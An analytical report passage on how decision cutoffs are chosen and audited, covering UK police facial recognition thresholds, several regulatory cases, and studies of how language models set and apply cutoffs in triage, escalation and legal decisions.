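The laboratory also pointed out that who the police search for can matter more than any bias in the software. If searches matched the mix of people police arrest, Black women would make up 9 percent of the people wrongly ranked first at a cutoff of 0.70, compared with 37 percent if police searched for every group equally often. But Black women account for about 1 percent of those arrested, so even the lower figure is roughly nine times their share.

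The scientists compared false positives at a cutoff of 0.80 because the differences were easy to see there, but 0.80 isn't a confirmed police setting. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches, which suggests a cutoff of about 0.80 or lower. The exact cutoff matters because the false positive rate for Black women is nearly four times as high at 0.75 as at 0.80.

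### A higher cutoff that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's results long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the chiefs knew of the bias from September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher cutoff, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

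At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would leave officers with nothing to look at in about 10,500 more searches. In the laboratory, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 identifications in every 100. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp and showed the whole face. A blurred still from a bus camera may score poorly even against the right person, so a high cutoff probably rejects more true matches in real investigations than it did in the test.

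The 42-percentage-point drop must have removed some real suspects and some innocent lookalikes. Nobody has published how many of each, and the choice of cutoff depends heavily on those numbers.

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, over a year after the chiefs received them. It wrote that the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. She called this disappointing and asked for "urgent clarity".

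For more than a year, the regulator couldn't have examined the decision because it didn't know about the underlying problem. Even after the results were public, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell journalists which cutoff was in use.

### The case for more leads

The police have a serious argument for the lower cutoff. Being on the list doesn't mean being arrested, and an operator can quickly dismiss a face that is obviously wrong, whereas a missed match can leave a violent man free. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study, which found that identifying a suspect typically takes minutes with the software and around fourteen days without it. The factsheet also gives the example of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. Police arrested him within 48 hours with the help of a search on security-camera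 images, and he was jailed for life.

In 2025 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, also urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. In Home Office research described in *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics*, 97 percent of people said such searches were at least sometimes acceptable, though they weren't asked about a cutoff.

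If the human check works, false positives do little harm and the cutoff should be low. The laboratory didn't test that check, which may be difficult because the software selects the faces most like the suspect's from 19 million, and some strangers look very much alike. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members are elected to oversee the forces, said this was "more by luck than design", according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The record also doesn't cover people whom police questioned and let go.

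Another weakness of the forces' complaint is that it was based on the number of leads. A tactic that produces four times as many names isn't four times as useful if most of the extra names are wrong. The chiefs may well have been right to return to the lower cutoff, but a month was hardly long enough to find out how many suspects they had missed by using the higher one.

They also had the option of replacing the software instead of changing the cutoff. The software dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the laboratory's tests, the new software found the right person every time and never listed a wrong one, for any group, across a wide range of cutoffs, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias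 reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. It is unlikely to do quite as well on poor images, but if it comes close, the dispute over the cutoff will mostly go away.

### What inspectors found in 2026

The good record on wrongful arrests didn't last. In an April 2026 briefing, POST, Parliament's science advice office, linked the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man that January.

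The Home Office had asked HMICFRS to inspect how forces use the searches, and the inspectors reported in November. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before anyone acted on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. These findings weaken the case for a low cutoff, which relies on officers to weed out incorrect matches.

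The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page from a company that sells face-comparison software. The 2024 figure was 56 percent. Police may have lowered the cutoff again or submitted better pictures, or the two figures may count different searches. An outsider who knew the cutoff could at least rule out the first explanation.

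The ICO has also been auditing police forces. By August it had made 107 recommendations to five forces, including that they check their systems for accuracy and bias, and the forces had accepted all 107 at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Many of the other recommendations concern where images come from and how long forces keep them.

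The government now plans a law on police use of the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If the standards cover cutoffs, somebody outside the police could then review a decision like the one in 2024.

### Published cutoffs for live cameras

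Police are much more open about the cutoffs for live cameras, which compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police has used a cutoff of 0.64 since July 2024, and South Wales Police uses the same number, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory recommended that cutoff. In South Wales, an officer who wants a lower one has to apply "with a full rationale".

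That requirement is modest, but it makes someone write down a reason and attach a name to it. Dawn Butler, a member of Parliament, has pointed out that police can still lower a cutoff without asking a judge.

Openness about the cutoff also lets outsiders check results against it. POST gives the Metropolitan Police's cutoff as 0.6, which the force describes as its minimum. It reports that the force's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, and that 962 arrests followed. These results are impressive, but they don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

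Essex Police uses a cutoff of 55 on different software, so the number can't be compared with 0.64. The force published its reasons for using 55 and commissioned two studies of bias, which disagreed. It then paused its cameras because of possible accuracy and bias problems, before the regulator's auditors arrived (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

It's hard to see how publishing a cutoff would help criminals avoid detection, though police could raise that objection. People can't adjust their faces to get a particular score, such as 0.63, and London and South Wales already publish their cutoffs. A likelier reason for the difference is that a false alert from a live camera happens in public, while someone wrongly listed in a database search may never hear about it. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the London cameras misidentified,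 says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he is suing.

### Rite Aid's false alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face matching in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the company in December 2023, alleging that the system had sent staff thousands of false alerts. Employees followed customers, told them to leave or accused them in front of their families, and in one shop they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

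The Commission could show that the system made errors without laboratory tests. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts about one person from over 130 shops across the country, as far apart as New York and Seattle, so some of the alerts had to be false. The complaint also alleged that false alerts were more common in areas where many Black and Asian people lived.

Systems like this send an alert when a score passes a cutoff, so a higher cutoff would presumably have stopped some of the 900. But the Commission's case was about how Rite Aid prepared and ran the system. It said the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false alerts afterwards, had loaded poor-quality pictures and had barely trained its staff. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme that it had already ended.

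The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company uses such a system after that, it must test it, tell people when it acts against them because of a match, answer their complaints in writing, and stop using the system if it can't control the risks. Under those terms, Rite Aid could pick any cutoff whose results it could defend. That may be sensible, because a regulator that set the number would have to reset it for every new version of the software. But the company would again be the first to decide how many innocent customers may be followed around a shop.

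### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and runs its programmes, takes a broader approach. It first published a standard set of questions about governance, data and models, privacy and computer security, with ethical questions in each area. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied those questions to nine systems, including ones that help decide on benefits and one that predicts where crime will happen.

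Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over outside suppliers and access to data, or no check for bias, as with the police's crime-prediction system.

This kind of audit can catch a cutoff that nobody is responsible for, because the auditors ask who owns the system and whether its design is documented. It is less suited to catching a bad cutoff that somebody chose openly. An agency could name an owner for the system, keep good records and secure its computers, and still investigate far too many families or far too few.

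The Court's follow-up, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), mainly counted AI systems, and found 433 across 70 organisations. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5 percent were in the public register of algorithms. Counting was a reasonable place to start, because auditors can't examine a cutoff in a system they don't know about.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

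Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and to publish the results. The main result is a selection ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but this law allows a New York employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The council left it to applicants, journalists and anyone who might sue under other discrimination laws to judge the published ratios.

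The ratio can also fail to reflect the employer's cutoff. If a tool only gives scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the shares of each group that score above the sample's median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median of 60. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 40 men and 20 women do, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5. The audit would comply with the rules but wouldn't show applicants the effect of the employer's cutoff.

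Selection ratios show whom a tool picks but not whether the people it turned down would have done the job well, so they don't measure its error rates.

Many employers don't publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do.

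In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city waits for complaints and had received only two in about two years, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The auditors checked whether companies followed the disclosure rules, and had no pass mark for judging the ratios.

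### Earnest's automatic rejections

Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell came closer to examining the content of a rule in July 2025, when she reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest had used what lenders call a knockout rule to reject applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders before anyone weighed the rest of their applications. Campbell said this risked unlawful discrimination.

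The second complaint was about a number, whereas the knockout rule about immigration status was a bright-line rule without one. Earnest's model for refinancing loans gave weight to the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. Two people with the same salary and bill-payment record could therefore get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. The Attorney General said that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that Earnest hadn't tested for it.

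She also alleged that staff could depart from the model without proper records and that some rejected applicants received inaccurate reasons. No court ruled on her allegations, but the settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair effects, document how it governs them and report back to her office.

She asked whether Earnest was entitled to use the rule at all, which few auditors do. But she was applying laws against discrimination, so she examined only what those laws cover. She would have had much weaker grounds to act against a lender that set its cutoff too high for everybody and turned away thousands of people who would have repaid.

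### What auditors seldom check

| Case | Authority to set the number | Reason for it | Error rates at it | Correct application | Remedy near the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK police database | No | No, though journalists found it | Yes, at five cutoffs | Yes | Little |
| Rite Aid | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch audits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Little |
| New York hiring tools | No | No | No, only selection ratios | Partly | Little |
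| Earnest | Yes, for the knockout rule | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Regulators and auditors focus most on whether a cutoff was applied correctly, as when inspectors compared American health plans' lists of psychiatrists with the treatment patients had received. They focus least on the authority for the cutoff and the reasons for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on Australian home care is unusual in making the remedy a main concern.

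Applying a cutoff is easier to audit than choosing one, because the auditor can compare the application with the policy. If the policy says 0.64, she can check whether the software was set to 0.64. But she may find no document that explains why the cutoff isn't 0.60, and nobody who remembers the reason.

Auditors also have a principled reason to avoid judging where a cutoff should be. Parliament has barred Britain's National Audit Office from questioning the merits of policy objectives, and many other audit offices observe similar limits. If the right cutoff depends on how people weigh missing an offender against wrongly suspecting an innocent person, an unelected auditor has no better claim to decide than anyone else.

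An auditor can examine the choice of a cutoff without making it herself. She can check whether someone decided on it, whether that person had the authority to, and whether the consequences were set out at the time. A police chief who passed those tests could still choose a cutoff that the auditor thought was too low.

### Testing the choice itself

To examine the choice of a cutoff, an auditor first needs results at neighbouring cutoffs. A false positive rate of 2.7 percent at 0.80 is hard to judge without knowing that a cutoff of 0.85 would have reduced it to 0.2 percent and lost 1.6 identifications in 100. The laboratory's table shows that such tests are feasible, but its photographs were too good to establish how the cutoffs would perform on those used in practice.

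Police could fill that gap from their own files. In 2024, about 42 percent of searches returned a possible match at the lower cutoff but not at the higher one. An auditor could take a random sample of 500 of those searches and trace their outcomes. If 50 led to the right person and 450 led nowhere, the lower cutoff would produce nine wasted leads for each suspect found. The auditor could also report how many of the wasted leads involved a visit or an arrest, and who was affected. If only 5 searches led to the right person, there would be 99 wasted leads for each suspect found. Police chiefs might accept nine but not 99, and the public could challenge their judgment. Open cases would make the early figures incomplete, so the auditor would have to repeat the check after a year or so.

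She also needs a record of who decided. For the database, that record would show who raised the cutoff, who reversed the change, what each group had read, and how they took account of the legal duty on British public bodies to consider equality. The council's documents contain some of this, including the reduction in bias and the damage to operations, but the public saw them only because journalists obtained them.

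The third thing is a list of the options that the decision-makers turned down, because they rarely have only two numbers to choose between. The chiefs could have rejected blurred pictures before searching, which would probably have removed some false matches while losing few good leads. They could have kept the low cutoff for murders and missing children, where a missed match is worse, and used the higher one for shoplifting. They could have had a second operator check every face that scored between the two cutoffs, without seeing the first operator's opinion. An auditor who found that nobody had considered any of these could fairly call the decision poor, whatever she thought of the number.

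All this takes time that would be wasted on a cutoff that decides which emails a council answers first. For a system that searches 19 million photographs, it would mainly take a few weeks of an analyst's time and cause some embarrassment. The planned oversight body could ask for all three before a force changes a cutoff, and could require forces to report the effects of the change within, say, six months.

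## How do language models behave when a decision needs a cutoff?

An auditor can ask the police why they use a cutoff of 0.64. A language model, an AI that answers questions in ordinary text, can make a similar decision without anyone having written down a number. Suppose a nurse describes patients to a model and asks whether each one should go to the emergency department. If the model says yes for high-risk patients and no for low-risk patients, its answers must switch somewhere in between, at a cutoff nobody chose.

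Researchers can locate a model's cutoff by giving it the same patient description in two separate conversations, asking only for the probability of an emergency in one and for a yes or no in the other. If the model answers yes for nearly every patient whose probability it puts above 20 percent and for hardly any below, its cutoff is about 20 percent, which implies that a missed emergency is four times as bad as a needless trip. Real answers don't divide this cleanly, so researchers fit a curve to them and take the cutoff to be the probability at which yes and no are equally likely.

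### Who should go to the emergency department?

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this method to emergency triage. They started from another team's test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer symptom-advice service. Doctors had written short descriptions of imaginary patients, and the main set contained 64 clear emergencies and 512 other cases. ChatGPT Health recognised 48 percent of the emergencies and needlessly advised going to hospital in about 10 percent of the other cases.

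The researchers gave the same descriptions to six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, for a total of 18 configurations. All 18 ranked the patients well, scoring at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

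With no instructions about costs, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and sent in 12 to 28 percent of the other patients. Even at the worst combination of those rates, 94 and 28 percent, a model would catch 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, with about 92 more needless visits, or roughly three for each extra emergency caught. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless visit should prefer that result to ChatGPT Health's.

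When nobody stated a cost ratio, the models' implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and varied with both the model and its level of reasoning. A hospital that switched to a newer model, or lowered the reasoning level to save money, could therefore change its triage policy without anyone deciding to.

The researchers then tested whether a plain instruction could move the cutoff. They told each model how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the ratios closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The cutoffs of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. The Claude models moved their cutoffs in the right direction but not as far as the instruction required, especially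 at the extreme ratios. An agency that writes "ten times worse" into its instructions therefore can't assume that a model will apply that ratio.

The researchers included GPT-5-mini, an older, smaller model, because ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on it. When they told it, with reasoning on, that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the cutoff alone would normally raise both, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

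An implied cost ratio can mislead if the model's probabilities are wrong, and most of the models in the study were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital's doctors could review a sample of local cases, state the ratio they want, and find the cutoff on the model's probabilities that best matches that ratio. Ordinary software could then apply the cutoff.

The study tests how models set a cutoff when their instructions contain no ratio and how they apply one when the instructions include a ratio. All of its models except GPT-5-mini were recent in mid-2026. It provides less evidence about deployed services, because the version of ChatGPT Health in the original test is no longer available and its instructions were never public. The patients were also fictional, and their descriptions were probably clearer than what a frightened person would type.

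### When a model hands the case back

An unsure model can also pass the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, looked for the cutoff at which models do this. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a person's time on the case, a model should act alone only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. At 75 percent, one decision in four is wrong, so the average cost of acting equals the cost of asking a person. More generally, if an error costs R times as much as asking, the cutoff is 1 − 1/R.

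The study tested eight models on records of real human decisions. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for instance that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

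This table shows the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, estimated from a line fitted to all its answers. The last column shows how bad an error would have to be, compared with asking a person, for that cutoff to be right.

| Model | Cutoff for acting alone | Implied cost of an error, compared with asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
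| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A cutoff over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would usually escalate even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its cutoff. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same company, but their cutoffs differ by 38 points, so GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction with an 80 percent chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate.

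The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. In 201 of 304 comparisons without the hint, they behaved as if they were more accurate than they really were. GPT-5-mini's average estimated accuracy, 80 percent, was close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of Wikipedia comments.

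Telling models how much worse an error was than escalating helped some more than others. When an error counted as four times as bad, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62 percent of the time and GPT-5-mini 65 percent, without being told this and with reasoning switched off. Telling them raised the figures to 64 and 76 percent. Reasoning alone gave 62 and 73 percent, and the two together gave 79 and 87 percent.

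The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the cost. The trained model made one error, when the two costs were exactly equal, and it did just as well on the film ratings, which were not in its training examples. But the hint supplied the hardest part of the calculation, and without it the score fell to about 84 percent because the model made up an accuracy figure and used that instead.

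This experiment tests how models set a cutoff when the prompt gives no costs, and how they apply one when it does. Escalating resembles flagging, but a model escalates because its answer may be wrong, not because the cutoff is contested. A model could predict a bank's loan approvals with 99 percent accuracy, and so never escalate, even if the bank's cutoff was far too strict. Most of these models are small or from 2025 or earlier. In a real agency, the cost of escalating would also depend on whether anyone had time to handle the escalated cases.

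### Can a model tell that a cost is missing?

An official who uses AI to flag contested cutoffs needs it not to make up accuracy figures. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) directly tests whether models can recognise that a decision depends on a missing number.

The study tested six small models that an organisation could run on its own computers, three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine first-year courses. The model must estimate the chance that the student will drop out and decide whether to offer academic support. The prompt says that unnecessary support costs 100 and that failing to help a student who then drops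 out costs 1,000. It doesn't give the cutoff for offering support, which is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9 percent.

The researchers first checked whether the models could handle cases with both costs present. They combined 200 cases with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the choice, including an insurance policy, a bet and a lawyer's fee, and ran each combination twice, for 16,000 prompts. When the models gave only a short answer, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply.

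Adding costs to the prompt also shifted the models' probability estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points, more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence about the student was the same. Richard Jeffrey's proposal that experts should supply the probability and let others decide relies on an estimate that stays the same whatever the stakes. With these models, an official would have to ask for the probability before mentioning any costs.

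To test how the model handles missing information, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the cases and filled the gap with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student's case, the sentence about the cost of unnecessary support became "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." An adviser's time has value, but the prompt doesn't include that value, so nobody can compare it with 1,000. The right answer is to estimate the risk, report that the cost of a false positive is missing, and make no decision. The model picked from four options: the false positive cost was missing, the false negative cost was missing, both were missing, or there was enough information to decide.

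Without training, and with short answers, the models chose the right option in 11 to 43 percent of cases. Half of the cases were complete, so a model that always answered "enough information" would have scored about 50 percent. The models must also have got some complete cases wrong, either by reporting missing information when there was none or by failing to answer in the required form. Asking them to reason first, or showing them a worked example, helped the larger models, but none scored above 87 percent.

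This changed a great deal when the researchers trained each model on its own earlier probabilities and the decisions that followed from them. The training taught consistency rather than better prediction.

| Trained system | Identified what was missing | Wrong decision when nothing was missing | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, short answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One model, with reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than with short answers |
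| Two models in sequence | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six |

In the last arrangement, one model only checks whether any costs are missing. If any are, it stops. Otherwise it passes the case to a second model, which was trained only on complete cases and makes the decision. The models did worse when they had to do both jobs in one reply, which gives an agency some reason to keep the check for missing values separate from the software that applies a cutoff.

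This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn one of the skills that flagging requires, but the task was easier than one an official would set. The model was asked whether it had enough information, and the prompt listed what might be missing. An official who asks "Should we offer this student support?" gives no such cue, and the experiment doesn't show whether a trained model would raise the problem without one.

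A trained model could also have scored well just by looking for a repeated phrase. In every sentence that stated a cost, one choice "leaves you" a certain amount "worse off" than the other, and none of the replacement sentences used that phrase. The researchers kept some of the eight descriptions out of training to see whether the skill carried over, but those used the same phrase. Finding a cost stated in unexpected words deep in a policy manual would be a much harder test.

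A missing cost is also only one kind of problem with a cutoff. The regulations for Carer's Allowance don't say how long a period officials should average earnings over, and a model with this training might learn to report a gap like that. But CMS's rule for rural health plans gives the number, 85 percent, so a system that looked only for gaps wouldn't flag it, even though patients and insurers disagree about where it should be. To flag it, a model would have to recognise that setting the number means weighing one group's interests against another's, and this experiment doesn't test that. The simulated AI reviews of food-assistance cases looked for a third kind of problem, a factual error where a payslip contradicts the caseworker's entry.

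Yamin and colleagues leave larger commercial models to future work. These models may do much better without training, since the larger models in the study generally did better when asked to reason. Small models still matter for public bodies, because an agency that can't send confidential files to an outside company may have to use one.

### Following the rule and making exceptions

Many cutoffs are part of a written rule that officials have some power to depart from. The best-known experiment on how a model handles this is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which tested GPT-4o. It is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o was far closer to the state of the art when the first version of the paper appeared in January 2025. Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had each decided the same war crimes appeal. Only the precedent was supposed to affect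 the decision, and it supported the conviction in some versions of the file and went against it in others. The defendant's attitude also varied, with remorse in some versions and mockery of the court in others.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions, but the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unrepentant. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so about 40 percent of the time. Law students in an earlier version of the study behaved much more like GPT-4o.

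GPT-4o upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent supported them and about three-quarters when the precedent pointed the other way, so it did not simply follow precedent. When the researchers told it to consider sympathy, it often mentioned the defendant's good works but then dismissed them. The instruction moved its decisions slightly closer to the judges', but only because it stopped following the precedent.

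Posner and Saran checked numerous other models and report largely the same result. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a later experiment in which human judges decided which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. Bar-Ilan University's summary of *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* covers about 50,000 decisions by people and by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2024 or 2025. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to be just, while the people balanced the two.

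If current models still behave this way, they would be better at applying a bright-line rule than at deciding when to make exceptions. An Australian assessor who can override the eight funding levels is supposed to do so only for the few people they don't fit. A model might apply the levels every time or, if its instructions were worded differently, largely disregard them.

Newer models did well on a broader test. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis* and used 128 of them to compare models. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's judgment and two flawed alternatives. One alternative applied the statute but ignored the circumstances, and the other relied on legal grounds that the case didn't support. The researchers classified each model's judgment by which of the three had the closest outcome.

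GPT-5.6's answer was closest to the real court's judgment in 120 of the 128 cases. Together, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 53 times out of 512, and 39 of those misses were on the rigid side. Three freely downloadable models, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed 185 times out of 384, and 125 of those misses were closest to the judgment with unsupported grounds.

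The commercial models gave the rigid outcome in about 8 percent of all cases, compared with 16 percent for the downloadable ones. They made fewer mistakes of both kinds and mostly eliminated one kind. The researchers' conclusion that the direction of failure changes with scale is therefore true of the mistakes, but it doesn't mean the commercial models are more rigid overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash's mistakes were split only seven to five between the two kinds.

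The classification also depends on the verdict and sentence rather than the argument, so a model could reach the "unsupported" outcome through defensible reasoning. The test treats the court's decision as correct, which simplifies scoring but is a problem if local courts are too harsh. Both this study and *Judge AI* test how models apply rules, but they can't show how a model would handle thousands of routine benefit claims, where the rule is usually a number and the file may be a page long.

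### The same facts in different words

A cutoff is hardly a fixed test if the result depends on how people write to a public body. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, took Americans' complaints about banks and other financial companies and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, education, social status and places. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other help, or nothing. Two were language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy.

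The main test used 1,000 complaints, or 72,000 rewritten versions. Versions written in older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better on average, but the gaps in how often the systems awarded money were all under half a percentage point. Decisions on individual complaints were less stable. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about awarding money differed 3.8 percent of the time and GPT-5-mini's differed 6.3 percent of the time. Across all 36 versions, GPT-5-mini gave mixed answers for 23 percent of complaints.

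GPT-5-mini awarded money in 11.4 percent of its decisions. If it had done so at random, its decisions on two versions of a complaint would have differed about 20 percent of the time, rather than 6.3 percent. So the facts mattered much more than the style, and Priest confirmed this by changing the facts. One edit added a documented bank error with a loss in dollars, and another described the problem as the customer's own mistake. The difference between the results of those two edits was at least 49 times the largest difference between styles. Style presumably matters most for customers whose complaints are near whatever cutoff the model is using.

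The prompt gave the models the share of cases in which companies had historically paid money, about 3 percent, but no cutoff for how strong a complaint had to be to receive money. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6 percent of its decisions and GPT-5-mini in 11.4 percent. Priest could control how often Jev awarded money by choosing a cutoff on the probability, but when Jev paid as often as GPT-4o-mini, its decisions were hardly more stable than GPT-4o-mini's.

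Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before deciding cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social status by 94 and 87 percent, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't clearly make individual decisions more stable. Some of the instability could have come from rewrites that accidentally changed a fact. Two other models checked a sample and flagged important changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites, but removing the flagged ones made little difference.

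The study tests how two older, small models and one specialised product apply a cutoff. Companies and agencies may not use the study's prompt, and real people who write differently also tend to include different facts, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in a real complaints office.

A model's decision can also depend on who argues the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided who should win. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63 and over 90 percent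 of the time, depending on which model was judging.

A model should be somewhat persuadable, because a hearing is pointless if nothing anyone says can change the result. A low figure isn't always a good sign, since a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones, or favours whichever side comes first, would also look hard to persuade. But the law allowed either answer in these disputes, and close cases about a standard such as "reasonable access" are similar. If a model decided those cases, an applicant with a skilled representative would probably have an advantage, as the applicant with a determined daughter may have with a human assessor.

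The experiment tested how models apply legal standards to hard cases, so it provides little evidence about routine claims where one answer is clearly right. It used models from 2025, which newer ones have surpassed.

### Settling a contested term without saying so

A model can also choose a cutoff while appearing only to read a rule. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models a question lawyers have argued about for decades, which is whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could get full compensation. Across 158,388 decisions, the answers depended heavily on the model. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 percent of the time. Both models are from 2025, and a person who consulted only one would have had little reason to suspect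 that the other would advise the opposite.

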